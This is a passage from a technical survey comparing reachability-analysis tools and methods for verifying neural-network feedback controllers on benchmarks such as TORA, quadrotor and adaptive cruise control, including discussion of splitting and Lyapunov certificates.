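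Wang and colleagues ran their 30 tasks on POLAR-Express, the range-based baseline of α,β-CROWN with Flow\*, and five other tools. The tasks had two to twelve state variables. Most came from six small benchmarks with four controllers each, and the rest included cruise control, spacecraft docking and quadrotors. They adjusted every tool's settings for each benchmark so that the computed sets would be similar in size, then compared running times.

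A task counts as settled below if the tool proved the property or showed that it was false:

| Tool | Link kept? | Tasks run | Settled | Undecided | Stopped with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Yes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | Yes | 28 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Verisig 2.0 | Yes | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| RINO | Yes | 17 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| JuliaReach | No | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | No | 30 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
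| NNV | No | 29 | 0 | 23 | 6 |

These results fit the test better than they fit the range and functional labels. By those labels, CORA and RINO would be range methods like NNV and the baseline, but they settled most of their tasks. Most of RINO's failures were crashes, which the group traced to division by zero. JuliaReach loses the link but uses better set shapes than boxes, and its results fall in between.

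On adaptive cruise control, the baseline ran for 1,806 seconds without reaching a conclusion, whereas POLAR-Express finished the proof in 2.8 seconds, CORA in 3.7 and RINO in 10.1. Verisig 2.0 also keeps the link, but it took 1,980 seconds for the same proof. CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on attitude control, a task with six state variables, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 8.6.

The hardest task was a quadrotor with twelve state variables. POLAR-Express was the only tool to complete the proof. NNV got through one control step, the baseline through three, and JuliaReach through 25 before its sets became too large. Verisig 2.0 spent almost five hours on the first step. CORA finished, but its sets failed to cover the simulated trajectories, so they were not valid overapproximations. CORA's results also deviated from those of the other tools on one small benchmark, which accounts for three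 of the 25 tasks it settled. These are faults in the 2023 software, not in the use of polynomial zonotopes.

The running times depend on how they were measured. JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up, but Wang and colleagues timed the first run to treat all tools alike. Memory allocation took up most of that first run, which lasted 16 to 21 seconds on almost every small task. TORA with a sigmoid controller, for example, took 19.5 seconds. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds on a task with the same initial set, target and number of steps, but with different hardware and newer software.

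Results on the same TORA task show roughly what the link contributes. The baseline of α,β-CROWN and Flow\* ran for 218 seconds without a conclusive result. CROWN-Reach, which uses the same kind of network bounds and the same plant software but combines them symbolically, proved the property in 7.1 seconds in the 2026 competition. With a controller that has ReLU neurons and a tanh output, the baseline failed after 109 seconds and CROWN-Reach succeeded in 5.9 seconds. The computers and settings were different, so the exact ratio of times means little, but a faster computer would not have let the baseline prove the property, because the sets it computed were too large.

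### Results from the ARCH-COMP competitions

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition that publishes results without ranking the tools. Each team prepares its own tool, and all the tools run on the same server. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV last took part in 2025, when Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks. In the table, V means verified, F falsified, a question mark undecided, and a dash that the team gave no result. The numbers are in seconds.

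| Benchmark | CORA 2026 | CROWN-Reach 2026 | immrax 2026 | JuliaReach 2026 | NNV 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.12 | V 0.49 | V 27 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | – | V 66 | V 25 |
| TORA, tanh output | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.04 | V 0.12 | V 64 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.04 | V 0.15 | V 118 |
| Unicycle | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | – | V 7.1 | ? |
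| Single pendulum | V 4.1 | V 0.65 | F 0.03 | V 4.1 | V 99 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | ? | V 67 | – | V 825 | ? |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | – | F 0.39 | ? |
| Airplane | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | – | F 1.9 | F 36 |
| Attitude control | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | F 0.92 | V 7.2 | ? |
| Quadrotor | V 33 | V 3,466 | – | ? | ? |
| Spacecraft docking | ? | – | – | ? | ? |
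| Navigation, standard controller | V 412 | V 135 | – | ? | ? |
| Navigation, robust controller | V 2.3 | V 22 | V 33 | V 7.6 | V 405 |
| Cart-pole | V 227 (smaller initial set) | ? | – | – | ? |

The twelfth benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has several controllers and runs in discrete time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV each verified three of its eight cases and falsified the other five. JuliaReach ran four cases and either verified or falsified each one.

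Little changed between the two years except that JuliaReach became faster after its developers rebuilt its Taylor-model libraries. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for TORA with the ReLU controller, and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum.

Falsifying a property shows almost nothing about error accumulation, because it takes only one real trajectory. JuliaReach, for example, falsified the airplane property by starting from one corner of the initial set. Excluding the collision-avoidance system and the two instances that the other tools falsified leaves 13 instances that require a proof. CROWN-Reach verified 11 of them, CORA 10, JuliaReach nine, NNV six and immrax four. CORA also verified the cart-pole from an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each dimension.

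JuliaReach therefore comes close to the tools that keep the link, partly because it splits the initial set. It used 240 boxes for TORA with the ReLU controller, 72 for the double pendulum and 21 for the unicycle. It needed no splitting for the other two TORA controllers, where it was also faster than CORA and CROWN-Reach. Without splitting, the volume of its sets for TORA can't shrink, but this proof doesn't require it to, because the initial box is at most 0.03 wide, the target is 0.3 wide in position and velocity, and there are only ten control steps.

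Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes can partly compensate for losing the link between controller and plant. NNV left the TORA task with the sigmoid controller undecided in 2023, but verified it in 2025 after its developers split the initial set into 384 boxes. The controller with the tanh output needed 768 boxes. For the single pendulum, which has only two state variables, NNV used 1,400 boxes and JuliaReach used 12. NNV's remaining results were undecided, which its developers attribute to their approach being conservative.

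Tools that keep the link between the plant's state and the controller's output also split the initial set into pieces. CROWN-Reach used 12 pieces for TORA with the ReLU controller, 225 for the double pendulum and 1,024 for the quadrotor. CORA proved the quadrotor property about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it did not verify the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach did. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only from an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary.

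The controller can matter more than the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size for the same robot, one with standard training and one trained to be robust to state uncertainty. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster, with 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the robust controller.

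#### Different problems and different tuning

immrax's results are not directly comparable with the others. It assumes that the controller updates its command continuously, whereas all the other tools hold each command until the next sampling instant. These are different physical systems, and a proof for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. On the single pendulum, three tools verified the sampled system in 2026, but immrax found a trajectory of the continuous one that violates the property.

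immrax's result for attitude control is unclear. Sasaki and colleagues' results table lists the property as falsified, but immrax's developers write in the same report that they verified it. If they are right, immrax verified five of the 13 instances instead of four. For adaptive cruise control, the developers used the interconnection mode, which keeps very little of the link between controller and plant. For the others, they used a newer method that encloses the states in polytopes and requires both linear bounds on the network to have the same slope.

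Each team also chose its own tool's settings. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's developers chose different tolerances, polynomial orders and splits for different problems. The results show how well a tool can perform when experts tune it, but not how much work an ordinary user would need to get the same results. The times also don't include the search for good settings. In the POLAR-Express comparison, the developers of one tool tuned all the others, so they may have missed better settings for them. This is at least one reason NNV's results on TORA differ between the two comparisons.

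No tool has yet verified the cart-pole or spacecraft docking benchmark on its full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that cart-pole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which repeats the exchange between network and plant many times. They attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear safety limit, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance from the target. CORA's developers instead report that the reachable set explodes over time while simulations appear stable. The size of the initial set also matters, since JuliaReach verified docking after its developers halved the range of initial velocities. In the 2023 comparison, POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified a docking task with a smaller network and a much smaller initial set in which velocities were fixed.

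### CLIPPER's comparison in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five tools on discrete-time versions of nine competition benchmarks, which give 12 instances. They count an instance as solved if the tool proves the property or, where the property is false, computes the reachable sets. In the following table, numbers are times in seconds, a cross means the tool reached no conclusion, and a dash means the tool does not support the instance.

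| Instance | Property true? | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | × | 12 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | Yes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | No | 0.3 | 17 | 13 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA, tanh output | No | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Unicycle | Yes | 79 | 13 | × | × | 3,941 |
| Single pendulum | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
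| Airplane | No | 15 | × | 61 | × | – |
| Attitude control | Yes | 3.5 | × | 20 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | Yes | × | × | × | × | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Yes | × | × | × | × | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | Yes | 865 | 265 | × | × | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | Yes | 106 | 7.4 | × | × | – |

CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify four each. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved the same four. Both require ReLU controllers, which rules out seven of the eight instances they don't support. The eighth, the airplane, has a ReLU controller, but the resulting optimisation problem is too large for them.

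Four of the 12 properties are false, so computing reachable sets for them measures scalability but cannot prove the properties. On the eight instances with true properties, CLIPPER completed six proofs and CORA five; immrax, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify completed three each, and CROWN-Reach completed one. CLIPPER leads CORA by one instance, attitude control.

CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also faster on the unicycle and on both navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason, because these vehicles turn and CLIPPER stores each set as an upright box, while CORA's sets can turn with the vehicle. CLIPPER can compensate by splitting more, but this takes time.

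#### How the conversion to discrete time affects the results

Akinwande and colleagues converted the competition's benchmarks from differential equations to discrete-time systems using Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length δ and adds the result to the state. The conversion follows the organisers' rule for discrete-time versions, but it can change the system's behaviour considerably.

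In TORA, the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ trace a circle centred on the origin, apart from a weak influence of the motor. Each Euler step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + δ²). With δ = 0.5, as for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, the distance roughly triples in ten steps. It starts at about 0.88, and no point of the target is farther out than 0.92, so the discretised cart soon moves too far out to reach the target. This can explain why both properties are false in discrete time although all five competition tools verified them in continuous time. The single-pendulum property is also false in discrete time, although most competition tools verified it in continuous time.

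For TORA with the ReLU controller, the paper gives a step length of δ = 1. After three Euler steps of that length, x₁ is near 2(x₂ − x₁), calculated from the initial values. That is between −2.8 and −2.4, and the motor can change it by at most 0.3. Every trajectory would therefore leave the safe range of [−2, 2] at the third step, whatever the controller did. Since five of the six tools certified this instance, the experiments probably used a different step length. If so, the running times may still be comparable with each other, but they aren't for the system the paper describes.

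CORA and immrax already had discrete-time modes, but CROWN-Reach did not, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to apply the Euler step directly to the plant's Taylor model. They kept the settings its developers had chosen for continuous time. CROWN-Reach then proved only one of the eight true properties. In the 2026 competition, it verified seven of the same eight benchmark instances in their original continuous-time form and reported no result for docking. Its weak performance in discrete time is therefore poor evidence about separate analysis, especially since it keeps the link between the controller's output and the plant's state.

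CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control may be due to the discrete dynamics or the settings. Akinwande and colleagues attribute them to the amount of computation its polynomial zonotopes need in high dimensions, but in the 2026 competition CORA verified attitude control in 5.2 seconds and the quadrotor, which has twice as many state variables, in 33 seconds.

The group took steps to make the comparison fair. They checked every setting against each tool's own competition scripts and found that CORA had been running with a single default configuration. They reran it with settings for each benchmark, which reduced the volumes of its sets but did not change which instances it solved. CORA crashed with the original setting for cruise control, so they used a coarser one. They also gave immrax the same split of the unicycle's initial heading that CLIPPER used.

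## When separate analysis is enough, and what joint analysis costs

NNV and JuliaReach do not keep the link between state and command, yet NNV verified six and JuliaReach nine of the 13 competition instances that required a proof. Whether losing the link matters depends on the plant, the horizon and how finely the analysis splits the states. Keeping the link also has drawbacks, and some methods avoid the problem by not propagating sets at all.

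### The case for separate analysis

Separate analysis is easy to build from existing tools and to prove sound, and engineers can replace the network tool or the plant tool without changing the other. The plant tool receives only an interval for each command, so its work does not depend on the network's size.

This is useful because verifiers can analyse larger networks alone than in a loop. Sasaki and colleagues make this point, noting that none of the competition's controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. To analyse a loop, POLAR-Express has to build a polynomial for every neuron.

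Separate analysis loses most of its speed advantage when the joint method uses affine bounds. CROWN computes affine bounds first and derives the output range from them, so discarding the affine bounds saves no work. On the double integrator, ReachLP was slightly faster than the separate method that used the same network bounds. Separate analysis therefore makes most sense when the network tool can return only a range or the plant tool can accept only a range.

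### When an output range is enough

Separate analysis can succeed only if the property holds no matter which state triggers which command.

Over a short horizon, this is often the case. In the one-variable example, the radius grows by a factor of |a| + |b|k per step, so a set that starts with radius r₀ stays below a limit R for about

ln(R/r₀) / ln(|a| + |b|k)

steps. With a = 1.1, b = 1, k = 0.6, r₀ = 0.1 and R = 1, the result is 4.3, so the proof works for four steps.

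Separate analysis also loses little precision when feedback is weak. If |b|k is small compared with |a|, it overestimates the radius after T steps by a factor of about exp(2T|b|k/|a|). For a = 1 and bk = 0.01, the computed radius after 20 steps is 1.22 times the initial radius, while the true radius is 0.82 times the initial radius, so the overestimate is only about 50%.

Over an unlimited horizon, separate analysis is enough only if the plant itself contracts strongly enough that |a| + |b|k is below 1. Suppose a = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 0.3. The radius then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step under separate analysis and 0.2 under joint analysis. If the output range is also too wide by 0.01 at each end, the radius under separate analysis settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, four times the 0.0125 that joint analysis gives with the same error. With several state variables and boxes, the condition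 is that every eigenvalue of |A| + |B||K| has a magnitude below 1.

Adaptive cruise control shows how much slack in the specification can help. In Sasaki and colleagues' version, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the gap must stay above a safe distance for five seconds. The gap starts at 79 or more, while the safe distance starts at about 52. Integrating the equations of motion shows that the property holds even if the controller commands an acceleration of 0.8 throughout. The analysis therefore only has to prove that the network's output never exceeds 0.8, and an output range is enough to prove this. This may be why NNV and immrax's interconnection mode both verified the benchmark.

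### Splitting the states

Splitting gives each part of the set its own output range. In the one-variable example, the controller's outputs over a cell with centre c and radius ρ are −0.6c ± 0.6ρ, and the next cell has centre 0.5c and radius 1.7ρ. The centre therefore moves as it does under joint analysis, and only the radius grows at the rate of separate analysis.

Ten cells covering [−0.1, 0.1] have radius 0.01, and the outermost centres are at ±0.09. After one step, the union of the cells has radius 0.045 + 0.017 = 0.062. The later results depend on whether the analysis splits the set again:

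| Step | No splitting | Ten cells at the start | Ten new cells at every step | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.145 | 0.0092 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | 20.2 | 2.02 | 0.00084 | 0.0001 |

Splitting only the initial set helps for the first few steps, when the movement of the cells' centres dominates. Each cell still grows by a factor of 1.7 per step, so splitting delays the growth by 4.3 steps without changing its rate. The final radius is about a tenth of the radius without splitting.

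Splitting again at every step does change the rate. If the analysis merges the results into one interval and divides it into m new cells, each step multiplies the radius by

|a − bk| + (|a| + |b|k − |a − bk|)/m.

In the example, this factor is 0.5 + 1.2/m. Two cells give 1.1, so the set still grows, but three give 0.9. As m increases, the factor approaches the one from joint analysis, because each cell's range applies to a smaller group of states.

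Jafarpour and colleagues describe such a scheme, and point out that earlier methods did not divide the state space again at every time step. Their algorithm encloses the current set in a box and divides it both coarsely and finely. The coarse division determines how many times CROWN has to bound the network, and the fine one determines how many boxes the plant analysis follows, so the algorithm can reuse the network bounds across many small boxes.

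With several state variables, merging the cells into one box reintroduces the wrapping effect. In the formula above, the matrix |A + BK| replaces |a − bk|, and |A| + |B||K| replaces |a| + |b|k. However many cells there are, the growth cannot fall below that of |A + BK|, which was 1.14 per step for the double integrator with halved gains. Keeping the cells separate avoids this, but dividing each one again at every step makes their number grow exponentially.

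#### The cost in higher dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With three cells per axis, four variables give 81 cells and twelve give 531,441. With ten per axis, four variables give 10,000 cells and twelve give a trillion. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) divided a two-dimensional input box into 10 parts per axis and then into as many as 50. This tightened their bound on the network's outputs but increased the number of boxes from 100 to 2,500. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend splitting mainly for sets that are large but have few dimensions.

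The work per cell also grows with the number of time steps. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes which states can lead to a target and solves two linear programs per state variable, cell and time step. With four variables, 100 cells and 50 steps, that is 40,000 programs. The method uses random samples to estimate where the true set lies and to guide the splitting into cells.

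Clavière and others faced the same problem with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They divided the initial states into uniform cells and, where the proof failed, halved the cells along all n dimensions. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, they report the first sound guarantees for the whole neural-network version of the system, but not a complete proof. They suggest splitting each cell only along the variable that most influences the system, which would produce two cells instead of 2ⁿ.

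#### One output range for every point on a grid

RoVer-CoRe, the method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025), takes splitting down to individual states on a grid. For each state, it computes a separate range of controller outputs, allowing for errors in the measured state. It then solves a partial differential equation on the grid to find the smallest safety margin along the worst trajectory from each state. The plant analysis receives only ranges, but each range applies to one state, so the link between state and controller output is kept to the resolution of the grid.

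Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV on a rover with three state variables, controlled by a network with two 128-neuron layers. Both methods computed the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set had 1.86 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's over a 0.5-second horizon and 3.17 times over a 2.5-second horizon. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a GPU, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores.

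They attribute the widening gap to wrapping, but that probably explains only part of it. Over a one-second horizon, NNV's set was 2.38 times as large when it enclosed the states in a box at each step, and 2.04 times as large when it did not. The lost link between controller and plant may account for some of the remaining difference. RoVer-CoRe's solution also contains numerical error from the grid, so the two guarantees are not quite equivalent.

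The grid in this comparison had a million points. In another test, the sensor error grew with time, so the grid of output ranges had a fourth axis of 100 points, and computing the ranges took about 30 minutes. At 100 points per axis, a grid for a quadrotor with 12 state variables would have 10²⁴ points.

### Controllers that choose among a few actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of commands. If every state in a set triggers the same command, separate analysis cannot lose the link between state and command, because the command does not vary within the set. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) uses this by training controllers on groups of states that share one action.

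VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system in the competition, is a controller of this type. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) introduced it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* as an open-source example modelled on early versions of real systems, and verified it by reachability analysis. Once a second, one of its nine networks scores each of nine advisories, such as "do not climb", and the pilot receives the one with the highest score. The previous advisory determines which network runs.

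Output ranges work well for this decision. If one advisory's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other advisory, all states in the set receive that advisory. CROWN-Reach runs this kind of check at each control step.

The aircraft's motion then adds no error. Let h be the other aircraft's relative altitude, v the pilot's own climb rate and a the pilot's acceleration. With time steps of one second,

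h(t+1) = h(t) − v(t) − a/2 and v(t+1) = v(t) + a.

In the competition, h starts between −133 and −129 feet and v starts at a known value. As long as all states receive the same advisory and the pilot responds with one fixed acceleration, each step shifts the interval without widening it, so it is still 4 feet wide after ten steps. JuliaReach took at most 0.02 seconds per case.

If two advisories are possible, the analysis can divide the states by advisory or apply both advisories to the whole set. Applying both is sound but includes some state-advisory pairs that never occur. In either case the calculation branches. The full benchmark also lets the pilot choose from up to three accelerations per step, so ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The competition therefore lets tools fix the choice of acceleration in advance.

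### What joint analysis costs

For controllers with continuous commands, the main drawback of joint analysis is that the number of polynomial terms or integer variables grows. Affine bounds avoid both but discard the network's curvature.

Joint analysis can also diverge, because the error intervals of Taylor models are not linked to the state. *Taming Reachability Analysis* gives an example with POLAR in which the error interval of the network's model grew from ±0.98 at the third control step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while the plant's grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

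Joint analysis also requires access to the network's weights. CROWN, POLAR and the mixed-integer encodings all work neuron by neuron, so they can't analyse a controller that a supplier provides only as a sealed program.

#### DeepNNC: the closed loop as a black box

DeepNNC avoids this requirement by only simulating the closed loop. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the initial state and searches for the smallest and largest value of each state variable over the initial set. Each simulation runs the real controller, so it keeps the link between state and command. DeepNNC solves a new optimisation problem for each time point, so errors do not carry over from one step to the next.

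Simulations alone can't bound the states between the sampled points. DeepNNC therefore uses a Lipschitz constant L of φ. If φ has the values φ₁ and φ₂ at the ends of an interval of length w, it can't fall below

(φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − Lw/2

anywhere in between. The algorithm computes this bound for every interval, splits the one with the lowest bound, and stops when that bound is close enough to the smallest value found so far.

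In the one-variable example, the state after five steps is x₀/32. Simulating from the two ends of the initial range [−0.1, 0.1] gives −0.0031 and 0.0031. If L is 20% above the true slope, these two simulations alone give a lower bound of −0.00375, compared with −1.42 from separate analysis.

The difficulty is finding the constant. L. Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid one exists by combining the constants of the plant and the controller. For one control period of length δ, their bound is (LᵤL_Nδ + 1) exp(Lₓδ), where Lₓ and Lᵤ limit the plant's response to the state and the command, and L_N is the network's constant. The bound adds the effects of the plant and the controller and ignores any cancellation between them, so multiplying it over many steps would bring back the growth of separate analysis.

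DeepNNC instead estimates L as the steepest slope between neighbouring sample points, multiplied by a safety factor r > 1. With few samples this estimate can be too low, though it approaches a valid value as samples are added. For example, if φ has the same value at both ends of the initial interval, the estimated slope is zero and the bound misses any dip between them. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as sound even if the user stops it early, but the proof assumes that L is large enough. DeepNNC's guarantees are therefore weaker than those of tools that bound every operation.

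DeepNNC is fast on small problems. On six benchmarks with four types of controller each, it took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds per case. Verisig 2.0 took 7 to 190 seconds on the cases it solved, and ReachNN\*, a parallel version of ReachNN, took up to 13,350 seconds. However, DeepNNC's times are for computing the reachable set at one chosen moment. The other tools also compute the sets at earlier moments, and DeepNNC would need a new optimisation for each of those.

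DeepNNC computed the smallest set by area in all six comparisons. In most cases, its set was about twice the area covered by simulated states, but in one it was about 26 times that area.

The method scales poorly with the number of uncertain initial variables, because it nests one search inside another. If each search needs ten points, four variables require 10,000 simulations and twelve require a trillion. Zhang and colleagues say that efficiency depends mainly on the number of variables and the estimate of L. For the airplane benchmark, which has six uncertain variables, they analysed only initial values in [0.9, 1] rather than the full [0, 1]. This was enough to find a violation, but a proof of safety would have to cover the whole set. They suggest using a space-filling curve to turn the search into a one-dimensional problem, but leave this to future work.

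### Certificates that replace propagation

A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from its resting state x\*. It is zero at x\* and positive everywhere else. If every step of the closed loop reduces V, trajectories keep moving towards x\*. The proof checks one step from every state in a region and propagates no sets, so errors cannot accumulate from one computed set to the next.

Li and colleagues explain how to check this with α,β-CROWN. Let g(x) = f(x, N(x)) be the closed-loop map again, and B a box around x\*. The verifier must show that every x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

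- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B, for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The states in B with V(x) < ρ then form an invariant set, which no trajectory can leave, and every trajectory that starts there converges to x\*. The second condition excludes the corners of the box, where V might not decrease.

Certificates can succeed where boxes fail. The double integrator with halved gains has the Lyapunov function

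V(x) = 0.2x₁² + 0.4x₁x₂ + 0.75x₂².

Multiplying out the closed-loop equations gives V(g(x)) = 0.6V(x), so V falls by 40% at each step. The level sets of V are tilted ellipses, which fit the motion better than upright boxes.

#### The check still has to be joint

The quantity to bound is V(f(x, N(x))) − V(x), in which x occurs three times. For the one-variable example with V(x) = x² and x in [−r, r], substituting the controller gives

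(0.5x)² − x² = −0.75x²,

which is negative except at zero. With a separate output range, the analysis also has to consider x = r with the command +0.6r, and this gives (1.7r)² − r² = 1.89r². Even if the analysis substitutes the controller into the plant, it must not bound the two V terms separately. V(g(x)) ranges over [0, 0.25r²] and V(x) over [0, r²], so their difference could appear to be as high as 0.25r².

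Splitting can compensate for this too. On a cell with centre c > 0 and radius ρ, separate analysis places the next state within 1.7ρ of 0.5c. V is sure to decrease if 0.5c + 1.7ρ < c − ρ, that is, if ρ < 0.185c. Cells must therefore be smaller nearer zero, but 19 of them cover the range from 0.001 to 1. The errors do not compound from step to step, so these cells are enough for any number of steps. But the number of cells again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

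A finite number of such cells can't reach zero, so many proofs leave out a small region around the resting state. For systems in continuous time, Li and colleagues verify that V decreases wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, and that trajectories can't escape through the sides of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V(x) ≤ c₂ then enters the smaller set V(x) ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. In the one-variable example, a controller that stays within 0.01 of −0.6x reduces |x| whenever |x| exceeds 0.02, the same limit that joint analysis with affine bounds reached.

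A barrier function h serves the same purpose for safety. It is non-negative on a set of safe states, and the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0, prevents trajectories from crossing the boundary h = 0. The system does not have to come to rest.

#### Checking the network alone against a safe set of commands

Certificates also allow the plant and controller to be analysed separately without ignoring how they interact. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are permitted in each state. A proof about the plant shows that any controller that follows the rule is safe for all time. The paper's method, VerSAILLE, then turns the rule into a property that an ordinary network verifier can check. If the network satisfies that property, the safety guarantee applies to the whole loop.

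In the one-variable example, suppose the state must stay in [−1, 1]. The plant is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), so the permitted commands lie between −1 − 1.1x and 1 − 1.1x. The verifier has to show that N(x) lies between these limits for every x in [−1, 1]. The controller −0.6x meets this condition, because the next state is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. Its output range, [−0.6, 0.6], is not enough to prove this, since the largest permitted command at x = 1 is −0.1. The network analysis contains no plant model, but it must compare each command with the state that produces it.

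#### What certificates require

Someone first has to find a suitable V, h or envelope. Engineers can train V together with the controller, but a failed check may mean only that the candidate was poor. The proof also has to cover a region of the state space, while reachability analysis follows only the states that the loop can reach from X₀. A system that is safe for 20 steps may have no invariant safe set, and then only a method with a limited horizon can succeed.

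In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) cover unlimited time in another way, by replacing the system with a finite number of regions and the possible transitions between them. They approximate the controller in each region by a linear model, so the command still depends on the state. They applied the method to an image-processing controller and found a promising region that could be verified, but some of the resulting questions were difficult for current network verifiers.
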